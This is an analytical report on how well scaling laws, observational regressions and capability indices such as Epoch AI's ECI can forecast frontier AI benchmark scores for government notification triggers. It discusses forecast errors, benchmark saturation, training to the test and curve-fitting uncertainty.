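*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty of predicting task scores to how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. A language model gives every possible answer a probability. The test compares only the listed options and marks the question as correct if the right one has the highest probability.

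Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three options have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if a single wrong option has the remaining 0.6. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change with scale, as well as the probability of the right one.

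The team measured how much this matters with five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the model's result and training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the right answer. Rescaling the probabilities to count only the listed options lowered the share to about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability, did not restore the lost correlation.

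These results are for single questions, and the successful forecasts for whole benchmarks show that average scores can still be predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues warn that shifts in probability among the wrong answers do not simply cancel out when averaged. A fitted S-curve can still account for their typical effect, but presumably only if larger models spread probability over the wrong answers much as smaller ones do. A change in the training text could alter that spread and produce a residual in the score even if the model had become no better at recognizing the right answers.

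An obvious remedy is to include the wrong answers in the intermediate loss. When Bhagia and colleagues tried this, the error fell on some benchmarks, but the relative error on MMLU for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong answer to every question separately. They leave open whether this is feasible, because those probabilities can differ by several orders of magnitude between models that assign the same probability to the right answer.

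A related dispute concerns "emergent abilities", a term that Wei and colleagues used in 2022 for skills that seem absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Critics replied in 2023 that the scoring rule can create such jumps. If an answer consists of ten tokens that must all be right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time produces the full answer 11% of the time. At 90% per token the figure is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%, so the score rises sharply while the underlying skill improves steadily. Changing the scoring rule does not remove every jump, though, and *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still treats emergence as an obstacle to prediction, together with the uneven difficulty of questions. The steadier measure is better for forecasting, but the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to a government, since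 an attack on a computer network that works up to the last step has still failed.

### Tasks without a regular trend

Researchers who report small errors have usually chosen benchmarks on which small models show some progress. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On only 18 tasks (39%) did the score closely follow a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or suddenly improved.

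Other methods may still be able to predict some of the remaining 61% of tasks. Lourie and colleagues count tasks with an S-shaped rise as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, but the two-stage forecasts rely on exactly that shape. Still, the 39% result shows how much good forecasts depend on the choice of tasks. The ladder study, for example, left BoolQ and another benchmark out of its main set of eight because their results were noisier. That is reasonable when developing a method, but a government worried about a particular dangerous skill has to forecast that skill even if its curve is irregular.

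Small changes in the setup also altered the trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The first group had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in one set of experiments because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trigger would therefore have to fix the wording and number of answer choices in its test, and the smallest models in the fit would have to be much weaker than the largest.

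Changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against loss for models trained on one of two collections of web text, C4 or RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on a collection of computer code. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits would have the same problem because they also depend on the choice of test text.

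### How far the forecasts reach

The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of extrapolation distance. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) varied only that distance. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and had the models write out solutions to mathematical problems. The problems listed no answer options, so the probability a model gave to specific wrong choices could not disturb the result as it does on a multiple-choice test. The score was the pass rate, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

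The team backtested the method by fitting a curve to models below a certain amount of compute, predicting the known result of the model with the most compute, and repeating this with higher and higher limits. On GSM8K, predictions for one attempt and for 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a model with at least about a thirtieth. When the fit included only models with less compute, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

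Within two orders of magnitude, the error settled at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. A forecast with that error would be between 47% and 54% if the true pass rate is 50%, and between 0.6% and 1.6% if it is 1%. The second range is narrower in percentage points, but its upper end is two and a half times its lower end. Tests of dangerous skills often start with very low pass rates, so a trigger that reacts to a doubling of the pass rate would be reacting to a change close in size to the forecast error.

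The number of attempts also changes the slope of the trend. In the GSM8K fits, the exponent on compute rose from about 0.12 at the lowest number of attempts to 0.38 at 10,000. A company that chose the number of attempts after seeing the results could therefore also choose the slope.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a written reference solution. On GSM8K, the constants of this fit remained stable even when the models used up to five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. The prediction errors were about the same as when predicting from compute, even though the stable constants suggested that this method could extrapolate much further. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, one of the constants was stable over only two orders of magnitude.

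Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of reference solutions in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They feed an expert's solution through the model and measure how well the model predicted each token, such as whether the token was among its top five predictions or how uncertain the prediction was. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 candidate "proxy metrics". For each benchmark, they pick the one that extrapolates best within the early part of the training run.

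The test used the first 80,000 steps of one training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, an 18-fold extrapolation. The proxy's average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The ranking of the methods varied by benchmark. On MMLU the proxy was off by 0.1 points and the loss forecast by 3.6, while on ARC-Easy the proxy was off by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by 0.1. Because each benchmark had only one endpoint, some of the near-zero errors are probably luck.

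| Study | Distance in compute | Typical error | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points | larger models with the same recipe |
| Patel and colleagues | 18 times | 2.4 points | the same model, later in training |
| Bhagia and colleagues | about 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points | larger models with the same mixture of text |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | up to about 100 times | 10% of the negative log pass rate | the most expensive model of one family |
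| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | four orders of magnitude | slight underestimate | one model on one benchmark |

A reasonable working limit for this baseline is extrapolation by a factor of about 100. Meta's result suggests that longer extrapolations sometimes work, but it is a single success, and its second stage also used larger models. Even at shorter distances, the published numbers are mostly average errors, whereas a trigger needs a prediction interval. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they do not provide calibrated intervals, and a dozen benchmarks from one set of models would provide little data for calibrating them.

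### One recipe and little reinforcement learning

All these forecasts depend on the large model being made in much the same way as the small ones, and results on GSM8K show how they can fail otherwise. The curve that Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted to the Pythia models has a floor of about 2 in the negative log pass rate at the lowest number of attempts, so it predicts a pass rate there of at most about 14%, however much compute a developer uses. The largest models of Krajewski and colleagues at Apple used only about twice as much compute as the largest Pythia model, but they solved about 58% of the problems, judging by the ratio of the absolute to the relative forecasting error. A tenth of their training text was mathematical reasoning. Differences in how the two teams sampled answers may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Krajewski and colleagues also found that models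 trained only on web text stayed at chance level in mathematics and code.

A developer can solve this by training a new ladder for each new recipe, but then the baseline no longer shows improvements in the recipe. If a better mixture of text adds 20 points to the large model's score, it will probably improve the small models too. The new ladder will then predict the higher score, and the residual will be close to zero. To detect the improvement, a regulator would have to compare the new ladder's forecast with the old ladder's forecast for the same compute. This can be done before the large training run begins, but it requires developers to keep their old ladders and test both on identical questions.

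The forecasts also cover almost only base models, so they leave out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks, and most other training after pretraining. Krajewski and colleagues note that such training can change accuracy and that the formulas may need to be extended to account for it. This omission is serious because most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 apparently came from training after pretraining.

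Patel and colleagues also ran a limited test beyond pretraining. They tracked the long-reasoning version of OLMo 3 through its later training and extrapolated their proxy metrics to nearly twice the compute, with an average error of about 4% of the range over which each metric had moved. However, they predicted only the proxies, not accuracy. The proxies and accuracy ranked the checkpoints similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84, but a trigger must account for the size of a gain as well as its direction. A twofold extrapolation within one run is also weak evidence of how well the method would work for a developer that increases its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold between models.

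The limited scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. Apart from Meta's flagship, the largest target is a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which Bhagia and colleagues predicted from the same ladder with larger errors than for the two smaller targets. Frontier developers have the recipes, checkpoints and compute to run much larger ladders. An outside body has none of these unless the developer provides them, and without them it can only compare finished models.

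## Regressions across published models

Developers and public leaderboards publish model scores, so an outside body can fit a trend to finished models without training any itself. Researchers call such a trend an observational scaling law. The simplest version fits a single S-curve of score against model size or training compute across models from many developers. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) fits curves of this kind.

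A single curve does not account for differences in how efficiently developers use compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists Microsoft's Phi-2 and the largest Pythia model with almost the same training compute, but Phi-2 scored 58% on MMLU and the Pythia model scored 26%, about what guessing would give. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) refitted Owen's type of curve to 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using parameter count as the only predictor. On 19 sets of reasoning puzzles, parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores. With that much scatter, it is not unusual for a model to score far from the curve.

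### Capability dimensions

Ruan and colleagues account for the differences between developers by adding a step between compute and the task score. They collected scores for 77 base models on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a programming test). The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes.

Ruan and colleagues then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most between models, then a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%. They interpret the first component as general capability, the second as reasoning, because it gives most weight to mathematics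 and code, and the third as programming.

Three equations connect these dimensions to compute, to the common benchmarks and to a new task:

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

B ≈ γS

logit(Y) ≈ βS + α

S is the model's position on the three dimensions, C is its training compute, B is its score on a common benchmark, and Y is its score on the new task. The logit, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), turns an S-curve into a straight line. Only θ_f and ν_f differ between families, so the method assumes that developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but that a given level of capability leads to the same task score whoever built the model. Within families with a consistent recipe, the first dimension rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

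The equations can also express capability as compute. Ruan and colleagues ask how much compute a model from a reference family, Meta's Llama 2, would have needed to match a given model's score on a task. By their fitted formulas, ten times the equivalent compute would raise a score of 50% to 73% on AgentBench, a collection of tasks for AI agents, to 88% on unscrambling words, and to over 99% on three-digit subtraction. Errors in estimated capability therefore matter far more on subtraction, where scores rise more steeply, than on AgentBench.

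### Predictions for stronger models

For their main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and predicted the scores of 30 models with more. They chose four tasks that earlier work had labeled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The capability dimensions predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. For the arithmetic tasks, the team lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because too many models in the original fit already had nearly perfect scores. They also removed GSM8K, a test of math word problems, from the common benchmarks because it partly measures arithmetic.

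The agent tests are closer to what a government would want to forecast. Ruan and colleagues withheld the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. They predicted the withheld scores from simple tests such as MMLU and HumanEval, using formulas fitted only to weaker models that scored more than 10 points lower. The predictions came close to the actual results. In the AgentBench formula, ten more points on HumanEval raise an expected score of 40% to about 46%, while ten more points on HellaSwag add less than one point.

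Three results on models from 2023 are thin evidence, and the forecasts were less accurate in a harder version of the test. When the team withheld the top 20% of AgentBench models, the forecasts were somewhat too low, so a trigger based on them would have tended towards false alarms. The models in the study also used only simple prompting and agent software, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. Even asking a model to write out its steps nearly doubled the slope of the fitted curve on GSM8K.

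The best evidence for the method comes from a test on models that did not exist when its formulas were published. Ruan and colleagues published the formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 new models, including the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up on the emergent tasks but were slightly off on GSM8K without written-out steps. A notification trigger needs this same procedure. Unlike the training experiments in the previous section, however, the formula predicts a task score from the new model's other scores, so nobody can calculate the expected value until someone has tested the model.

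Such tests do not need many models. A well-chosen set of 12 gave almost the same curves as all 47, but randomly chosen sets did much worse. A rule based on these tests would therefore have to specify which models to use for comparison.

### Efficiency and specialization

Ruan and colleagues use their equations for forecasting, but the same equations can divide a surprise into two parts:

logit(Y) − [β(θ log C + ν) + α] = β[S − (θ log C + ν)] + [logit(Y) − (βS + α)]

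The left side is the model's total deviation from what compute alone predicts. The first term on the right is unusual efficiency, or how much more capable the model is in general than its compute predicts. The second is unusual specialization, or how much better it does on this task than its general capability predicts.

Suppose there is only one capability dimension, S, which equals log₁₀ C − 24 in the reference family, where C is training compute in FLOP. On a test of computer hacking, the logit of the score is 1.5S − 3. Three developers each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, so the expected capability is 2 and the expected score is 50%. All three models score 80%, which is 1.39 above expectation on the logit scale.

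| | Capability measured on other benchmarks | Hacking score expected from that capability | Actual score | Efficiency | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2.9 | 79% | 80% | 1.35 | 0.04 |
| Model D | 2.0 | 50% | 80% | 0 | 1.39 |
| Model E | 2.4 | 65% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Model C is as capable as a reference model with eight times the compute, and its hacking score is in line with that. A regulator should probably test it for other dangerous skills, because they may have improved too. Model D's developer has improved its hacking and little else, perhaps by training on it or by building better tools around the model. This concern is narrower but just as serious, and a general capability index would not show it. Model E has improved both in general capability and in hacking specifically.

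The largest Llama 2 model was trained with 37 times as much compute as Phi-2 but scored lower on HumanEval, at 30% compared with 49%. Ruan and colleagues caution that Phi's developers trained it partly on text written by other models, and that its compute total leaves out the compute used to write that text. Meta specialized Llama 2 by training it further on code to make Code Llama. At the smallest size, this raised the HumanEval score from 13% to 34%, while the MMLU score fell from 44% to 31%.

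### The best attainable score

So far the baseline has been a typical model. A government may care more about the best result that developers can get from a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this level with quantile regression. Ordinary regression draws a line through the middle of the data, while theirs draws one that 98% of models should fall below:

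q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, the curve rises from y₀ to y₀ + L, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fit penalizes each point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a point the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on the hardest MATH problems, 54% on MUSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science).

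Record scores are simpler to use, but they tend to rise whenever more people submit models, even if nobody has found a better method. A single odd model can also set the record. A one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they point out that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement in method, while an isolated spike may come from leaked questions or tuning to the benchmark.

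The boundaries were tested over time by dividing the leaderboard's models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitting a boundary to each of the first three, and checking it against models from the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models exceeded the boundary, especially in the earliest comparison.

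A trigger that fires for every model above the boundary should fire for 2% of models. A deviation of 2 points, though small for a forecast, would make it fire for 4% of models or for none, depending on the direction of the error. The average error over all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant threshold that ignores compute. The test covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so it doesn't show how well the boundary extends to larger training runs.

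Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 further models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, even for new model families. MATH was again the main exception, and its boundary had moved up mostly for models trained with the most compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with the stable compute boundary because developers now train small models on far more text, which raises their training compute but not their size.

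Post-training may explain why MATH behaved differently. Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so most of the performance on those two benchmarks came from post-training. The horizontal axis doesn't include post-training compute, so if a developer uses ten times more compute for reinforcement learning, the model will appear to have become more efficient. The boundaries moved most on tasks where post-training compute matters, and it probably also matters for many of the skills that worry governments, such as hacking.

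### Hidden compute

Calculating efficiency requires a model's training compute, which leading developers often keep secret. Ruan and colleagues had no compute figures for any of the GPT and Claude models in their agent tests, but they could still predict those models' agent scores because that step needs only benchmark results. An outsider can therefore calculate a closed model's specialization but not its efficiency.

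Estimates of compute are a weak substitute. If an estimate for Model E were three times too low, the model's expected capability would be about 2.5 instead of 2, and its apparent efficiency would disappear. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the few frontier models whose compute Epoch AI lists, scores on the hardest GPQA questions clearly rose with compute, but scores on MATH and a mock mathematics competition did not. A compute trend line would therefore hardly work as a baseline for frontier models in mathematics.

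Even with full disclosure, it would be unclear which line to use. Ruan and colleagues' equations give every model family its own constants. A line fitted to a new family would already include the effect of any improvement in its training recipe, so the improvement would not show up in the residual. The same is true of a line fitted to a new ladder of small models. Using a fixed reference family avoids this, but the average residual will then rise as methods improve.

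The large number of models on a leaderboard also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Most of the models are modified versions of a few base models, and all versions of one base model count as having the same compute. Zhang and colleagues list only 26 base models with at least ten versions in any one period, so several thousand scores contain only a few dozen independent observations of how compute affects the boundary.

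### Training for the test

Developers can raise benchmark scores by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark, without using its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines how this practice distorts comparisons. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper's finding that such training can make scores look more predictable, and that its growing use over time makes newer models look better than older ones.

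Practicing on the common benchmarks can distort both parts of the split. Suppose Model E's real capability is 2.0, but its developer raised the measured value to 2.4 through such practice. The model then looks more efficient than it is. It also looks less specialized, because the inflated capability raises the expected hacking score from 50% to 65%. Practice on harmless tests can therefore hide more than a third of a real jump in a dangerous skill, even if the developer didn't intend to hide it.

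Zhang and colleagues tried to detect inflated scores by comparing two mathematics tests. MATH-500 was older than all the models in the comparison, while AIME 2025 appeared in February 2025, so only later models could have trained on its questions. Across 90 models, those released after AIME 2025 did slightly better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). This result is somewhat reassuring about leaked questions, but the comparison is a weak test for training on similar tasks, because practice in competition mathematics would raise both scores.

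### What the dimensions measure

The split also depends on whether the first component measures general capability. Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size. When he applied Ruan and colleagues' method to the leaderboard data, one component explained about three quarters of the variation and correlated moderately strongly with parameter count (R² of 0.53). If the component measured only size, the efficiency term would just compare a model's size with its compute.

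An R² of 0.53 leaves almost half of the component's variation unexplained. Kearns proposes an alternative model in which size influences several capabilities and the scores contain measurement error. In this model, the largest factor explains 41% of the shared variation, compared with 72% in a standard factor analysis. However, the largest factor also explains 41% in a version that leaves out size and only converts the scores to logits. Much of the factor's dominance therefore seems to come from using raw scores, which bunch together near the top and bottom of a test.

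The choice between Kearns's method and that of Ruan and colleagues makes less difference for forecasting. Kearns withheld one set of puzzles at a time and predicted the scores of the top 20% of models from the rest. His model had an average squared error of 1.16 on the logit scale, compared with 1.47 for theirs and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

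The split between general and specialized capability depends heavily on which dimensions count as general. An excellent coding model's high score on a hacking test will look like ordinary capability if programming is one of them, and like specialization if it isn't. The choice of common benchmarks raises a similar problem. Ruan and colleagues found that their forecasts fitted less well on transcribing words into phonetic symbols, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covered that skill. A rule would have to fix the benchmarks and their weights in advance, and replace tests that the best models have nearly solved.

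Kearns's results also indicate roughly how large a specialization residual must be to be meaningful. With the method of Ruan and colleagues, the typical error for the median set of puzzles was about 0.8 on the logit scale, equivalent to forecasting 50% when the result is about 70%. Model E's specialization of 0.79 would be about the size of a typical error, and Model D's 1.39 would be less than twice that size.

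## Benchmark scores and capability indices over time

Fitting a line to benchmark scores over calendar time requires no data on training compute, so outsiders can do it even for models whose developers publish only test results. But the measure must stay informative for years, and single benchmarks rarely do. Because scores follow an S-curve, steady improvement looks slow while a test is too hard, then sudden, and then appears to stop once the best models solve nearly everything.

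### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, covered most of this curve within eight months of the test's release in March 2026. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that the best model scored 0.5% at launch and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. OpenAI's new flagship scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% in November, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The last column converts these like-for-like scores to logits, which straighten an S-curve.

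| 2026 | Best model | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 1.3 |

The score rose by about 7 percentage points a month between March and July, and by about 24 a month between July and September. On the logit scale, it rose by about 1 a month in both periods. An analyst who extended a straight line through the March and July scores would have predicted about 40% for September, which was more than 20 points too low. A straight line through the logits would have predicted a score in the 60s. The monthly gain on the logit scale then fell to about 0.3, but one benchmark is not enough to tell whether AI progress slowed or the remaining puzzles were unusually hard.

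The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this difference to the software. Comparing Opus 5's 30.2% with Astra's 99.9% would therefore count the effect of a software change as six weeks of progress.

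Converting scores to logits doesn't make a nearly solved test a reliable measure of progress, because small differences near 100% become large. thezvi gives Astra's score with the provider's harness as 98.6%, 1.3 points below the launch-day figure. On the logit scale, that discrepancy is about twice the whole gain from July to September.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids these problems by combining easy and hard tests. Epoch AI introduced it in October 2025 and bases each model's value on at least four scores, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who answered different questions:

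Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In item response theory, the formula gives the chance that a person answers one question correctly. Ho and colleagues apply it to the average score on a whole benchmark because many developers don't publish results for individual questions.

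The steepness, α, is lower when a benchmark's questions vary more in difficulty. The score rises from 12% to 88% over one unit of capability if α is 4, and over four units if α is 1. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty therefore stays useful for longer.

Models that took several tests connect the benchmarks to each other. In this made-up example, both tests have a steepness of 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
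|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, the old model's capability is 0 and the middle model's is 2, because 88% has a logit of 2. The middle model's 12% on the hard test has a logit of −2, so that test's difficulty is 4. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 4. This puts it four units above the old model, although the two never took the same test. If the hard test had a steepness of 2, its difficulty and the new model's capability would both be 3. To estimate the steepness, analysts need several models that took both tests.

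Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairings. They estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores plus a penalty for extreme values.

Benchmark scores alone do not determine the capability scale's zero point or unit, so the paper uses WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to set both. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points.

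The index is calculated without release dates or training compute, yet the measured capability of the best models rises almost linearly with time. This makes the index a convenient trend baseline. It also correlates closely with the logarithm of METR's task lengths (R² of 0.85).

### The current rate and its uncertainty

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. With newer data and a start date of September 2024, its estimate is 14 points a year. Ho and colleagues found a rise of 0.55 units a year over the whole period they studied (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is equivalent to about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16).

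Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. A least-squares line through their scores rises by 14.2 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 16. The interval is probably too narrow because it assumes independent errors, and OpenAI made ten of the 13 models.

At 14 points a year, one month of progress is about 1.2 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in a single model's score. Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, scored 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of progress. The interval for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, is less than half as wide. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI defines the scale by fixing the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and uncertainty tends to grow with distance from these two models.

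Each new benchmark result can also change the scores of old models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's earlier table, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the newer one. Its score rose by 1.3 points, equivalent to about a month of progress, although the model had not changed. A notification trigger would have to name one edition of the index, or require Epoch AI to recalculate the baseline and the new model's score together.

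### Eight candidate curves

A rate of 14 points a year is useful as a baseline only if a straight line describes the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested this with eight kinds of curve, in which y is the measure of capability and t is the time in years:

| Curve | Form | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | a jump and a new pace for reasoning models |
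| Line with an optional breakpoint | one or two connected lines | at most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite capability at date t₀ |

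The team applied all eight to four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Because the second measure is a logarithm, an exponential curve fitted to it means that the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking. The third was a mathematics index that the team built from individual questions in several tests, including FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools.

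Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, because a more flexible curve can always fit past data more closely. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curve, and repeated this to the end of the series. Before seeing the results, Epoch AI chose its main criterion, the average error over the six months following the fitted data.

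Epoch AI ran the comparison on record-setting models only, on the main numbered releases of three companies, and on two versions of the daily record. It tested the ranking's stability by removing single models or short blocks of days and checking whether another curve took first place. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as a serious competitor. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

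The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and the reasoning split did best across the three. WeirdML showed none, and a single line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions as restricted as WeirdML's. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

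The three positive results are not fully independent, because the ECI and the mathematics index both include MATH, FrontierMath and a mock mathematics competition. All three measures also lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

The reasoning split has a drawback as a baseline: nobody could have fitted it before September 2024, because the second group of models did not exist. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn then would have slightly underestimated the following year. An official who adopts the split today likewise cannot fit a line for the next new kind of model until such models exist, and someone will have to decide when a model is different enough to get its own line.

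### Similar fits, different forecasts

On each of the three accelerating measures, Epoch AI found that several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. Such curves stay close together within the range of the data but diverge when extrapolated beyond it.

The record scores in Epoch AI's newer table show how fast this happens. The next table gives least-squares fits of four curves to the records up to June 2026. The typical miss is the root mean square distance between each curve and the past scores.

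| Curve | Typical miss | Expected in mid-November 2026 | Expected in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line since March 2023 | 3.0 points | 167 | 175 |
| Quadratic since March 2023 | 2.2 points | 174 | 188 |
| Line through reasoning models only | 1.1 points | 168 | 176 |
| Quadratic through reasoning models only | 1.0 points | 170 | 180 |

The two curves for reasoning models fit the past data almost equally well, and in June 2026 they were 0.6 points apart. The projected gap grows to about 4 points by June 2027, or more than three months of progress at the current rate, and to about 10 points by June 2028. It widens because the squared term in the quadratic has little effect within the period it was fitted to, but a rapidly growing effect beyond it. The four forecasts for June 2027 span 13 points, or about 11 months of progress.

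thezvi reports an ECI of 173.4 for Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 is about 5 points above the line through the reasoning models, which makes it more than four months ahead of trend. It is also just outside that line's 95% prediction interval, which runs from about 165 to 171. On the quadratic since 2023, however, the same model is slightly below expectation.

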